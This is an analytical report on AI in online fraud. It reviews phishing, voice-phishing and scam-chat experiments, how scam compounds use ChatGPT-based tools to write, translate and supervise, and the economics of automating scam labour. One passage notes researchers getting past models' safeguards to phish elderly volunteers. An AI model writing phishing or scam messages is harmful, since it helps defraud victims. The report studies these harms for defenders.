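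"On par with human experts" is a fair summary of those numbers, but the comparison is weaker than it sounds. Each group had about 25 people, so the true rate behind a result of 54% could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 70%. The experts also wrote a single email about research opportunities for their whole group, while the program tailored one to each recipient. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figures because it is the journal version of the study, not a second experiment.

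A far larger experiment found that a person still wrote much more effective personalized phishing emails than models did. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) worked with a German university on its regular phishing training for 7,741 staff and found public information online about 4,010 of them. Models wrote personalized emails to 3,310 of these people, and 10.0% clicked. A senior researcher wrote individual emails to another 100, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each, and 24.2% clicked. About 4% clicked on generic emails, whether a person or a model had written them.

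The human emails went to only 99 working addresses, but their lead is too large to be luck (the plausible range for their 24.2% rate is roughly 17% to 34%). The two teams probably disagree because they tested different things. Czybik and colleagues chose small open-weight models that an attacker could run privately, while Heiding and colleagues used one of the best commercial models of 2024. Czybik's human also wrote to each person individually, which is harder to match than one shared email. Czybik's recipients knew a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the rates. Both teams found that automatically personalized emails beat generic ones. Neither team tested a strong 2026 model, so it is unknown whether one would close the gap with a careful person.

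Czybik and colleagues also report that personalization by a model "almost triples" the click rate, which is probably too high. Most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information about them, who seem to click less on any email. Small control groups of staff with public information also received the generic emails, and they clicked on the model-written one 5.6–7.6% of the time. The click rate for personalized emails was about one and a half times that, and about twice the rate for the generic email written by a person. For the staff with the most public information, the benefit nearly disappeared, at 6.3% against 5.6%. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material, their emails kept fewer of the specific details and drifted off the subject.

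A click alone does not cost the victim anything. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, Bethany and colleagues (2024) tested roughly 9,000 employees of a large public university and recorded who entered data after following the link. The emails appeared to come from inside the organization, and those written by a model worked about as well as those written by communications professionals. The emails were generic, so the result fits Czybik's finding that it makes little difference who writes a message sent to everyone.

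Students and university staff are not typical fraud victims. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) describes a test on 108 older volunteers in California, recruited through a seniors' community and a computer club. After getting past the models' safeguards, the researchers sent each volunteer one to three model-written emails with individually tracked links, and some volunteers clicked. The researchers sent no human-written emails for comparison, so the test can't show whether the models did better or worse than a person would have.

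In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write phishing emails for 180 American workers using four levels of personal detail, from the name of the workplace to a colleague and a shared project. The workers knew the emails were fake and said what they would do with each. The share who said they would open the link rose from 31.9% at the lowest level to 43.0% at the highest. Wrong details backfired, as when an email mentioned lesson plans to someone who never writes any.

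The workers had typed in all these details themselves, so the experiment poorly imitates an attacker who has to find them online. It is closer to a long scam, in which victims supply such details. A model that uses those details accurately would have a real advantage, though the 43% measures what people said they would do, which may differ from their behavior.

### Phone calls

Phone fraud run from call centers and prisons requires people who can listen and respond without long pauses. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested whether a language model could do this in live voice phishing ("vishing") calls. Their system turned the other person's speech into text, passed it to a language model, and read out the reply in a synthetic voice. They paid 240 people to play employees of an invented company who had both sensitive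 and harmless information.

The system got sensitive information from 52% of the participants. The researchers had split them into four groups and given each a different level of warning about such calls. The system succeeded with 77% of the group that got no warning and 33% of the group that got the strongest. About two-thirds of all participants found the conversation realistic. But the secrets were made up, so participants lost nothing by giving them away, and they had agreed to take the call, while a real target can hang up immediately. The experiment also had no human callers, so it doesn't show whether a competent fraudster would do better or worse.

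Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, compared AI with humans, but used recordings and transcripts of scam calls instead of live calls. They asked American adults who heard or read a call whether they would do what the caller wanted. Across 4,100 participants and five kinds of scam, 16.5% said they would or might, and the figure reached 36% for the scam in which a relative seems to be in trouble. The best synthetic voices were rated about as highly as human ones, and sometimes slightly higher.

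The 16.5% includes people who were unsure, so it is an upper limit on how many said yes. Participants listening to a relative in distress were presumably hearing a stranger's voice and imagining that it belonged to their own family, which makes it hard to tell whether the 36% is too high or too low. The story also seems to matter a lot, because a human recording of a fake charity appeal got nearly as much agreement (about 33%). How persuasive listeners found the caller predicted their answer better than anything else the researchers measured. Participants recognized real human voices as human less than half the time, which suggests that they had become suspicious of every caller.

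Because a recording can't answer questions, this experiment gives little evidence about whether a model could keep a doubtful person on the line. The best comparison of live AI and human callers comes from outside fraud. Jabarian and Henkel, in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated the interviews and made the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. Interviewing somewhat resembles sorting targets in the first stage of a scam, since both require getting a stranger to reveal useful facts about themselves. But job applicants want the conversation to go well, unlike most people who get a scam call.

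### Extraction

The evidence is weakest for the stage in which the victim loses money. None of these experiments asked real people to hand over their own money. The app in the seven-day study was free, and anyone could delete it. The buyers in Squire's benchmark spent imaginary dollars.

Squire cites earlier work in which Fang, Bowman and Kang built voice agents that carried out common phone scams from start to finish. This shows that software can complete the mechanical steps in order, which is much easier than persuading a frightened or doubtful person to go along with them.

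Researchers could run a better test by giving participants money to keep, having either a model or a trained person try to talk them into a fake investment, and paying back any losses afterward. This would resemble the first small deposit in a real scam, but not later deposits, when victims may be borrowing money in the hope of recovering what they have already lost. No ethical experiment can recreate that situation, so evidence about the later part of extraction will have to come from real cases.

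### Accounts, kits and laundering

Every researcher who contacted people began with something that a fraud operation has to buy or steal. The seven-day study had working WhatsApp accounts, Figueiredo and colleagues got phone numbers from a commercial provider, and Czybik and colleagues had the university put their mail server on its list of approved senders. In a separate check, the university's filter flagged only one of their 3,949 emails, so it would rarely have blocked them for their content. But an operation that sends thousands of messages from new accounts also has to deal with platforms closing those accounts. Squire's benchmark leaves out creating listings, user accounts and payment accounts, and she says that a working scam would need all of them as well as a way to move the money.

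None of these experiments tests whether a model can get a bank account in someone else's name, keep it open despite the bank's checks, or move stolen money through it. The lack of tests doesn't show that models are useless for these tasks. Recruiting a money mule depends partly on persuasion, which models are good at, and a bank could let researchers test model-made documents against its identity checks. But a launderer most needs an account that belongs to a real person or company, and a model can't produce one by writing well.

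Researchers have paid more attention to kits. Roy and colleagues found that four commercial models could write phishing emails and build websites imitating trusted brands, according to Czybik and colleagues. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) extends this work to models that write and run code on their own. A fake login page takes much less work to build than the trading platforms described earlier. Building those platforms is mostly ordinary programming, so models can probably do much of it, but none of these experiments tested this.

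The table rates the evidence for each role. Results from real people who didn't know they were being tested count for more than stated intentions, and both count for more than conversations between models.

| Role | What researchers have tested | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Seller of data, accounts and photos | Finding public facts about a target: accurate and useful for 88% of people in the email experiment by Heiding and colleagues. Nobody tested the supply of stolen data or accounts | Moderate for research on targets, none for supply |
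| Affiliate | Emails that get clicks, but no advertising | Indirect |
| Chat operator, first contact | Clicks on emails in real inboxes (Heiding and colleagues; Czybik and colleagues) | Strong that personalized emails beat generic ones; mixed on whether models match skilled people |
| Chat operator, trust-building | One week of chat with 22 people (Gressel and colleagues) | Promising but thin: one small study with amateur human partners |
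| Phone caller | Live calls with invented secrets (Figueiredo and colleagues); reactions to recordings (Heiding and colleagues) | Moderate, but no live comparison with human fraudsters |
| Extraction specialist | A free app; small payments by simulated buyers (Squire) | Weak: no real person's money |
| Kit developer | Imitations of brand websites, but no trading platforms | Moderate for simple pages, none for whole platforms |
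| Supplier of companies and papers | Nothing | None |
| Money mule | Nothing, including recruitment | None |
| Launderer or payment provider | Nothing | None |
| Video stand-in | Nothing | None |
| Team leader, courier, marketplace operator, recruiter, guard or protector | Nothing | None |

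## Which jobs have fraud operations handed to AI?

By late 2024, workers in scam compounds were using language models every day, mostly to help them write to victims. Such assistance was much more common than automation, where the model does the task without a person. The difference largely determines how many people an operation needs. A chat operator who pastes a model's replies into WhatsApp still needs a desk and, in a compound, a bunk and some of a guard's time. Replacing the operator with a program that answers victims directly removes those needs.

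### Help for chat operators

Gressel and colleagues started asking about AI partway through their project, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from late 2024 into 2025 said ChatGPT was part of the daily work. Bosses who feared surveillance by the Chinese government told operators to avoid Chinese models. After weeks of training, operators followed a standard routine of pasting text into ChatGPT and pasting the answer into the chat with the victim.

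Fraud workers pasted rough drafts into a language model and asked for a rewrite in a particular style, such as that of an upper-class professional. They asked for translations to write to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. They also pasted in a victim's latest messages, or the whole conversation, and asked for a reply. Gressel and colleagues call all of these uses routine, meaning that at least 75% of the 34 insiders (26 or more) described each one. The researchers give bands instead of exact counts, so we can't tell which use was most common.

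Drafting replies is the job closest to being automated because the model writes what the victim reads. The operator only chooses what to paste in, reads the draft and decides whether to send it. This takes little work, but an operator who reads each draft would probably notice slips like those the program made in the seven-day chat experiment.

In Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used 'to Help Scammers Do Their Thing'* (2025), Duncan Okindo, a former forced worker, described posing as a Texas cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean producer in messages to American real estate agents. ChatGPT helped him sound convincing, down to the local expressions. It also helped him meet his quotas, but he was still responsible for them. His bosses expected him to keep at least ten "clients" in conversation at all times and to get at least two agents a day to deposit money.

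Software vendors have since removed the need for copying and pasting. For *Deceptive by Design*, a study for the Washington research nonprofit C4ADS, Di Girolamo (2026) interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines about the programs they used, then examined the programs' code and marketing. One program, KT Smart Translation, lets a worker log in to accounts on 14 social media platforms from one window and translates the chats as they happen. It uses four translation services, including ChatGPT, that together cover more than 100 languages.

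KT also has four built-in chatbots. One of them, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, is for role-playing. The worker gives it information about a profession, which it stores and uses to suggest fitting replies. Di Girolamo thinks this may let people with little education pass as experts in technical fields, but he infers this from what the software can do and didn't measure whether victims believed the characters.

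*US tech powers global scam industry* (Associated Press, 2026), part of an investigation with the television program FRONTLINE, gives the fullest record of one worker using KT. The reporters interviewed three dozen current and former scammers, including Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a scam center in Myanmar. He posed as Ella, a 28-year-old Singaporean woman, and had four days to make each victim fall in love with her. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people through dozens of profiles. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in at least 17 countries in a single month, including a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, a port officer in Argentina and a security guard in Poland.

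Koorimannil can't have had conversations with all 50,000 people. At 100 chats a shift, he would have talked to about 3,000 people in 30 shifts, even if every chat had been with someone new. He could have doubled or tripled that on busy days and still reached only a small part of the list. Most of the 50,000 probably got only an opening message, which scammers were already sending in bulk before language models existed. The variety of countries is harder to explain without AI, because Koorimannil's native language is Malayalam and no ordinary worker can chat in all the languages his targets spoke.

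Fraud operations have largely automated translation, so workers can chat with victims without a human translator. But translation is one task within the chat operator's job, and automating it didn't remove the operator. According to Di Girolamo, automated translation lets fraud operations recruit workers regardless of which languages they speak. That makes chat operators easier to replace with other people, which weakens any bargaining power they had.

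### Programs that answer by themselves

None of the 34 insiders described a fully automated trust-building stage. Gressel and colleagues had heard reports of automated first contact, and they saw automation increasing there and in early trust-building. Insiders also described pilots, which the researchers call "emerging", meaning that less than 35% of interviewees (at most 11 people) reported them. In some pilots, models wrote varied opening messages, and in others, one operator used a model to keep up conversations with several victims at once. Insiders said the main obstacle to further automation was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying a model provider.

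These interviews are more than a year old, and most of the project's interviewees were low-ranking workers, who may not have known what the software team was testing.

The most detailed case of automation in use is a scheme that OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) calls Date Bait. OpenAI says it very likely ran from Cambodia. The scheme reached young men in Indonesia through paid social media ads for an invented dating and escort service. The ads linked to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist. It asked the men to choose from a menu of women and relationships, then sent them to Telegram.

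On Telegram, human operators using ChatGPT worked alongside automated messages, and OpenAI doesn't say how the conversation was divided between them. Once the man trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over. The mentor used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed him to pay for a series of "missions", each more expensive than the last. The scammers then invented a large final fee and blocked him when he had paid all he could.

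The chatbot worked alone only at the start. It offered a menu to men who had already clicked on an ad, which is much easier than courting a stranger for weeks. Mistakes did little harm, since the operation lost only one ad click when a man gave up at that point. The scammers tracked the performance of a department called the "Reception Team", which suggests that people still did part of the receptionist's work.

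Date Bait took escalating payments from its targets for small tasks, so it is weak evidence on whether a program could run the trust-building stage of a long investment scam. The scammers' own messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify either figure. OpenAI found that AI-written content alone did not seem to determine whether a campaign reached people, and it credits much of Date Bait's engagement to targeted ads.

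Vendors also sell ready-made software that replies automatically. The 007TG suite, the other set of tools Di Girolamo examined, included SCRM Champion (SCRM stands for social customer relationship management), which brought conversations from 15 platforms into one dashboard, suggested follow-up messages and could reply automatically using OpenAI's models. Di Girolamo did not establish how often scam centers let it answer victims unattended. Ordinary companies also use this kind of software, for example to answer customers at night.

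TRM Labs, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, makes the much stronger claim in *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (August 2026) that AI chat has replaced scripted human operators in conversations with victims of romance-baiting scams. If that were true across the trade, it would be the biggest change to the division of labor so far. But TRM Labs doesn't say how many operations or conversations this claim is based on. It reports that the share of scam reports in which AI was part of the scam has risen about 13-fold since 2022. That figure includes deepfakes and fake "AI trading" products as well as chatbots, so it can't show that chat operators have lost their jobs.

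Other evidence from 2026 suggests that operations still want people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on July 31, describes a network in or around Poipet, Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for much of its writing, including job ads for "chatters" that offered flights, accommodation, meals, visas and work permits. The offer of flights suggests that the network had not automated its chats. In February, The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* (2026) quoted an official named Jetton, who had not seen AI reduce the number of people trafficked into Southeast Asia but expected that it would.

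*Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026), the most recent account, from November, reports that operators leaving Cambodia were recruiting experienced workers through Telegram and rebuilding in smaller groups. Some of those workers may do jobs other than chat. Still, if AI chat has replaced human operators on the scale TRM Labs describes, there should be some sign of it in recruitment, and so far there isn't.

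### What OpenAI can and can't see

OpenAI's reports are valuable because they record what scammers typed, rather than relying on scammers' memories or vendors' advertisements. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which covers networks probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, found that scammers mostly fitted AI into their existing methods and used it for simple tasks such as translation. This agrees with the interviews.

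A few operations were more ambitious. One network had ChatGPT write detailed biographies for fake investment experts and then messages in their voices. Another invited people to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen accounts discussed their investments. One account posed as the expert and the others as investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had written the whole discussion in advance and translated it from Chinese in one block. Scripting the discussion didn't require a model, but the translation made it easy to use the same script on a foreign audience.

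OpenAI's records cover only its own accounts, so they miss operations that run an open-weight model on their own computers or use only a competitor's model. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the people behind the accounts it banned increasingly seemed to use several models. The records can also miss scam centers that reach OpenAI's models through a vendor. When a chat operator uses KT, the request to GPT-4 presumably comes from the vendor's account, with nothing to identify the scam center. OpenAI banned three accounts linked to scams after the Associated Press shared its findings.

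The networks that OpenAI catches may also be the careless ones. In Date Bait, some users told ChatGPT that they worked in scams, including at least one who asked for tax advice and gave "scammer" as their occupation. Operations with staff competent enough to automate more of the work may be better at staying hidden. OpenAI's cases are therefore good evidence of the uses they document, but weak evidence that scammers don't use models in other ways.

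### Extraction and paperwork

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that extraction was too important to hand to a machine, and senior staff still do it. But OpenAI's cases show that they now get help from AI. Date Bait's mentors had ChatGPT write and translate their pressure messages, and one scammer shared a letter that demanded payment to correct an invented data error in the dating system. ChatGPT also compiled daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned, and the scammers' own figure for how much they hoped to take at the end.

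Scammers also use models to make fake documents. In a scheme OpenAI calls False Witness, which it also traced to Cambodia, scammers posed as law firms that could recover money for fraud victims. Translation was their most common use of ChatGPT, but they also made fake attorney registration records and a fake New York bar association card. The Poipet network generated images of passports, legal notices and stock purchase confirmations, as well as a fake trading screen. This takes work away from whoever used to forge these, though the forgeries only have to convince victims who already partly believe the story.

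TRM Labs reports that professional criminal services use AI to make identity documents for opening cryptocurrency exchange accounts and to get past checks that a live person is present. It has not seen AI used to move ransomware proceeds between wallets, probably because ordinary software already automates that step. This observation concerns ransomware, so it is only suggestive for fraud, but criminals who steal cryptocurrency by deception can use the same laundering services. According to TRM Labs, the difficult step is converting cryptocurrency into ordinary money, which still requires passing identity checks and using money mules.

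### Watching the workers

Much of the AI in scam centers serves the people in charge. KT records every chat and can translate it into Chinese, so a Chinese-speaking supervisor can check what a worker is telling a victim in Polish or Arabic. Before such tools, a supervisor who didn't know the language had to trust the worker or find someone who could read it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* (2026), which summarizes the Associated Press reporting, places Koorimannil in the Tai Chang compound, where KT reportedly monitored his performance while supporting his conversations. He said he was beaten for poor results. He later paid 500,000 rupees (about $5,300) for his release.

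The 007TG suite included a monitoring program, CloudSeven, that logged working hours, took random screenshots of employees' desktops, and produced AI-generated reports on their behavior. CloudSeven's code could call more than 20 models and model providers from the United States, France and China. The suite's SCRM Champion also produced performance reports and tracked emotional changes in a target's replies, which Di Girolamo thinks could show managers how well a worker was winning the target over.

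The evidence that scam centers used CloudSeven is weaker than the evidence for KT. Di Girolamo chose which of the suite's 13 products to examine based on how much data he could get, and he couldn't establish which AI models, if any, the monitoring component used. His description is best read as an account of what a manager could buy.

OpenAI's records show managers using AI, often for routine administration. A scam center, very probably in Myanmar, used ChatGPT to organize schedules, draft announcements, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage financial accounts. In Date Bait, ChatGPT translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers and tracked each department's performance. People in the Poipet network used it to record workers' debts, salary deductions, fines and loan repayments, and to translate discussions of visa overstays. Some of their conversations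 referred to apparent detention and escape attempts.

AI could either reduce or increase forced labor in online fraud. Programs that talk to victims reduce the need for captives, but programs that translate orders, read every chat and track debts make captives cheaper to manage. So far, the field evidence is stronger for the second effect.

### New and enlarged jobs

Some operations now employ AI specialists. Gressel and colleagues found in-house software teams working on automating first contact, face-swapping and translation tools. One specialist told them in November 2024 that language models kept targets engaged and saved time. These teams are probably small, since technology staff were only part of the 13% in the Myanmar division who worked outside first contact and trust-building. Insiders also described an emerging practice in which managers collect prompts that work well and distribute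 them to operators.

Vendors of chat software existed before language models and have added AI to their products. One of them, 007TG, dates to 2017, according to Di Girolamo. In 2024, someone apparently connected with 007TG advertised for a freelance engineer to build SCRM Champion with AI and automatic translation. By late 2025, 007TG had branches in eight countries. It said its products helped Chinese businesses expand abroad, and Alibaba Cloud's marketplace carried both tools that Di Girolamo examined. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1589* (2026) reports that wallet records connect 007TG to at least four scam networks that together received at least $75 million, though nobody knows how much of that the software helped bring in.

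007TG closed in December 2025, saying that hackers had disabled its systems, though Di Girolamo couldn't confirm the reason. Pages that had advertised its suite then sent visitors to a different product, whose website Chinese authorities had seized, so at least some of the demand probably continued after 007TG closed.

AI has changed the job of appearing on video calls more than it has eliminated it. At least three-quarters of the 34 insiders described using synthetic media, typically a short face-swapped call to prove that the persona was real. The software puts another face on a live speaker, so the operation still needs a person on the call, but no longer one who looks like the photographs. TRM Labs says that face-swapping and voice cloning are increasingly replacing stand-ins. After a September 2026 operation against scam centers, police in Phnom Penh let journalists try AI software for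 manipulating images.

Yet in late October 2026 a recruiter on Telegram was offering $4,000–5,000 a month for what seemed to be a modeling job in Pakistan, with shifts from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m., or noon to midnight in New York. Le reports that the ad fits a pattern identified by Moses Ngeth, a Cambodian security analyst who has read thousands of such ads over three years. The recruits, usually attractive women, appear on video calls in romance scams. The same recruiter wanted a "real model" in Vietnam for "European love stories" and another in Malaysia.

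The pay is nearly three times Pakistan's annual income per person, which suggests that the right people are hard to find. The word "real" also suggests that at least some operations don't consider software good enough, although one recruiter's wording is weak evidence. Ngeth's ads show that the job exists, but nobody has published counts showing whether AI has increased or reduced the number of people doing it.

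### Role by role

In the table, "unchanged" means only that no source reports a change. No role counts as fully replaced, though first contact comes nearest because of Date Bait. In reports from the second half of 2026, the Poipet job ads change the entry for recruiters to "assisted", and TRM Labs' findings on identity documents strengthen the case for suppliers of papers. TRM Labs' claim about chat operators would change trust-building to "replaced", but it has no numbers behind it and operators are still recruiting, so the entry stays at "assisted".

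| Role | Status | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller of data, accounts and photos | Assisted for photos, otherwise unchanged | Makes profile pictures | Obtain the data and accounts |
| Affiliate | Assisted | Writes ads and gives advice on targeting | Pay for the ads and run them |
| Chat operator, first contact | Assisted; partly replaced in Date Bait | Writes openers; greets and sorts people who click on an ad | Answer most replies |
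| Chat operator, trust-building | Assisted | Translates, polishes and drafts replies | Run the conversation and send the messages |
| Video stand-in | Assisted | Changes the face and sometimes the voice | Appear on the call |
| Extraction specialist | Assisted | Writes pressure messages and forges letters | Decide what to demand and deal with resistance |
| Team leader or manager | Assisted | Translates chats and orders, compiles reports, keeps records | Set quotas and punish workers |
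| Kit developer | Assisted | Helps with websites and makes fake trading screens | Build and run the platform |
| Supplier of companies and papers | Assisted | Makes forged documents | Register companies and find people to lend their names |
| Recruiter | Assisted | Makes job ads | Bring workers to the site |
| Launderer or payment provider | Mostly unchanged | Makes identity documents for opening exchange accounts | Move the money and turn it into cash |
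| Money mule, courier, marketplace operator, guard or protector | Unchanged | Nothing reported | All of the work |
| AI specialist | New | | Build and adapt tools inside the operation |
| Vendor of chat software | Enlarged | Translates, suggests replies and reports on workers, as part of the product | Develop and sell the software |

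## When is a model cheaper than a worker?

The insiders who told Gressel and colleagues that captives were cheaper than models were comparing two prices for the same conversation. The price matters because most conversations earn nothing. Suppose a fraud operation talks to 1,000 people. Each conversation costs *c*, a share *p* of the people end up paying, and the operation keeps a sum *S* from each payer after fees. It spends 1,000 × *c* and takes in 1,000 × *p* × *S*, so it makes money only if

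*p* × *S* > *c*

Chat operators apply the same test during a conversation. They can't recover the hours already spent on a target, so continuing is profitable only if the money they could still get, multiplied by the chance of getting it, exceeds the cost of the remaining work. They therefore drop unpromising targets early.

### Why some scammers put people off on purpose

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, used this condition to explain why scammers mentioned Nigeria, which many readers already associated with scams, when they could surely have named another country. In one online collection of scam emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned some other West African country.

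Herley's answer is that sending the email costs almost nothing, while answering the replies takes a lot of labor. Someone who writes back for a while and then sees through the story is a pure loss. An absurd email puts off nearly everyone who would back out later, so the few who reply are the likeliest to pay. A more plausible email would find more victims and still earn less. (Herley writes the condition as *p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, where *G* is the profit on a payer after the cost of the conversation. Replacing *G* with *S* − *c* gives the inequality above.)

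In his example, 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 would pay if approached, and a payment is worth ten times the cost of a conversation. Approaching everyone loses money, because only one conversation in 100 leads to a payment, and that payment covers the cost of only ten. So the scammer has to guess who will pay. If the scammer can rank a payer above a non-payer 90% of the time, the most profitable strategy is to approach 34% of the payers and 1.3% of everyone else. That yields 340 victims and about 1,300 wasted conversations, and the scammer never contacts the other 660 people who would have paid.

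If conversation becomes ten times cheaper and everything else stays the same, the best strategy on Herley's curve is to approach 82% of the payers and 18% of everyone else. The scammer gets 818 victims instead of 340 and wastes about 18,000 conversations instead of 1,300. Total spending on conversation rises by about a sixth. The scammer can therefore filter less strictly and use a plausible story that draws in people who would have laughed at the old email, because it costs little when they back out.

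Herley may be wrong about the Nigerian emails. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he had no data on which emails succeed, and suggests that newcomers with little money may stick to a cheap, familiar format. The arithmetic still holds, because it depends only on conversations being costly and scammers having some way to guess who will pay.

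A simulation in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) suggests the same. It modeled a scammer who decides, message by message, whether the other person is a real victim or a decoy run by a defender. At the normal cost per message, the scammer abandoned 14% of conversations. At a quarter of that cost, the scammer abandoned none, and the average conversation grew from 9.9 to 12.8 turns. Most of the model's values are assumptions, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

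Romance baiting filters its targets later, during the chat. An opening text that looks like a wrong number puts nobody off, so chat operators sort the targets by asking questions. A model could do that sorting for very little money, but any target who reaches the senior staff still takes up their time. If models take over the chat, the strict filter will probably move to the handover to senior staff.

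### The price of a chat

Squire gives the clearest figure for what a model costs. Its simulated furniture scam cost $18.12 for 1,200 chats, or 1.5 cents each. That covers both the seller and the buyer, but a real scammer would pay only for the seller. For the seller alone, the four cheapest models cost less than half a cent per payment received. Claude Opus 5.5, which rarely got paid, cost about 13 cents per payment.

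The insiders gave no figures for the cost of a human chat, so this section assumes that a captive worker costs $30 a day in food, lodging, guarding and equipment. Koorimannil, the trafficked worker who posed as Ella, typically handled 100 chats a day. At that rate, each chat would cost 30 cents.

If a launderer takes 13% of Squire's $70 delivery fee, the operation keeps $60.90. Dividing the cost of a chat by $60.90 gives the share of people who must pay the fee for the operation to break even.

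| | Cost of the conversation | Payments needed to break even | Cost with a social media account included | Payments needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.5 cents | 1 in 4,000 | 86.5 cents | 1 in 70 |
| Worker (assumed cost) | 30 cents | 1 in 200 | $1.15 | 1 in 53 |

The model saves much less once the cost of accounts is included. Gressel and colleagues report that scam operations often pay $70–100 for a profile set up with identity documents. The table's account columns assume an $85 account that survives 100 chats before the platform closes it, which adds 85 cents to every chat whether a model or a worker writes the messages. This reduces the model's saving from 95% on conversation alone to 25% overall. If platforms closed accounts after 20 chats, the saving would be only about 6%.

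An operation also pays for phone numbers and for someone to keep the software running, and it loses work when a model provider bans its account. Most of this applies whether a person or a program does the work, so it makes the choice between them less important but doesn't make the worker any cheaper.

Long scams cost more per target because the model has to reread earlier messages, or summaries of them, every day. The closest evidence on their price is *Victim as a Service* (2025), which describes Chatterbox, a system in which models posed as victims and kept up long conversations with more than 500 scammer accounts. The models cost about $2 a day when Chatterbox was busiest. The assumed worker costs 30 cents per chat per day, so Chatterbox was cheaper if it had at least seven conversations going at once, which seems likely given the total. The $2 doesn't include the cost of human supervision.

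This makes the insiders' claim hard to accept if it refers only to the price of models. They made it between late 2024 and 2025, around the time of Chatterbox's bill. By November 2026, 100 of Squire's short chats cost $1.51, which is probably less than it costs to feed the worker who would otherwise write them. If the price of model access was ever the main obstacle, it no longer is for short scams, and probably isn't for long ones either. But scam centers in Cambodia were still advertising for chat staff in 2026, so something else must be holding automation back.

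One possibility is that the insiders were counting the cost of building and supervising a reliable system. Another is that an operation can take more money from a captive than it spends on keeping him. One insider told Gressel and colleagues about a charge for "breathing seaside air", one of many inflated fees that workers have to pay off. Captors also sell workers to each other and collect ransoms. ProPublica describes Fan, a Chinese man held captive in 2021, whose captors sold him twice within a year. Each sale raised the debt he had to pay to go free, which went from $7,000 to $15,500. A program can't pay a ransom, so an operation that replaced Fan with one would lose that income as well as his labor.

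### Twice the output, the same senior staff

Suppose that models double what each chat operator can do. In the Myanmar division of about 300 people, this would affect the 261 chat staff, while the other 39, including the extraction staff and launderers, would work as before. Suppose also that the operators now hand over 200 victims a month, which is as many as the senior staff can handle.

The division's income also has to be estimated. Peck (2025), in *Asian scam operations are hauling in $40 billion every year*, reports a UN estimate of just under $40 billion in annual profits for the region's scam centers. OPB's *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border* (2026) gives the UN human rights office's figure of around 300,000 workers. Dividing profits by workers gives roughly $133,000 per worker per year, or $3.3 million a month for a division of 300. This average is rough because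 the two estimates come from different offices and years.

| | Chat staff | Victims handed over | Victims who go through extraction | Money taken per month | Money laundered per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 261 | 200 | 200 | $3.3 million | $3.3 million |
| Operators' output doubles | 261 | 400 | 200 | $3.3 million | $3.3 million |
| Output doubles and the division halves its chat staff | 131 | 200 | 200 | $3.3 million | $3.3 million |
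| Output and extraction staff double | 261 | 400 | 400 | $6.7 million | $3.3 million |
| Output, extraction staff and laundering double | 261 | 400 | 400 | $6.7 million | $6.7 million |

If only the operators' output doubles, no senior staff are free to take on 200 of the victims each month, and the division earns nothing extra. It could instead halve its chat staff and earn the same money with about 170 people instead of 300. At $30 a day per captive, having 130 fewer would save $117,000 a month, or about 3.5% of its income. Doubling the extraction staff and the laundering capacity would bring in another $3.3 million. An operation that can expand either of them would gain far more by doing so than by cutting chat labor, so cheaper chat alone is a weak reason to rebuild the business around software.

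The senior staff could instead choose the best 200 of the 400 victims. If those victims lose 50% more than the average, the division takes $5 million a month, but the launderers would have to move 50% more money. Selecting victims this way eases a shortage of extraction staff but worsens a shortage of laundering capacity.

Neither group would really stay the same. Models already give extraction staff some help, and some chat operators could probably learn the job, although bosses would have to trust them with valuable victims. C4ADS (2026) found that the 007TG software could track targets and pass them from one scammer to another, which would shorten the handover. Launderers are often outsiders, so a division can buy more of their time, but the money still has to go into accounts, and the supply of money mules is limited.

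Satyam and colleagues simulated a scammer with that supply fixed at 50 mule accounts. When they made contacting people eight times faster, the accounts ran out in 0.08 days instead of 0.68, after about the same number of conversations (672 against 681), and the scammer earned the same amount from each conversation. This result follows largely from the setup, because the scammer permanently loses an account whenever a decoy learns its details. Real operations can pay to recruit more mules.

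### Warier victims

Cheap models let fraud operations hold more conversations, but they don't increase the number of people who will pay. If several operations use them on the same population, each finds fewer people whom the others haven't already robbed or put on their guard. According to a Global Anti-Scam Alliance survey that Amerhauser and Goodwin cite, 57% of adults worldwide said they had experienced a scam in 2025. But experience doesn't always protect people. Herley suggests that someone who has fallen for a Nigerian email may be more likely to fall for an offer to recover the money.

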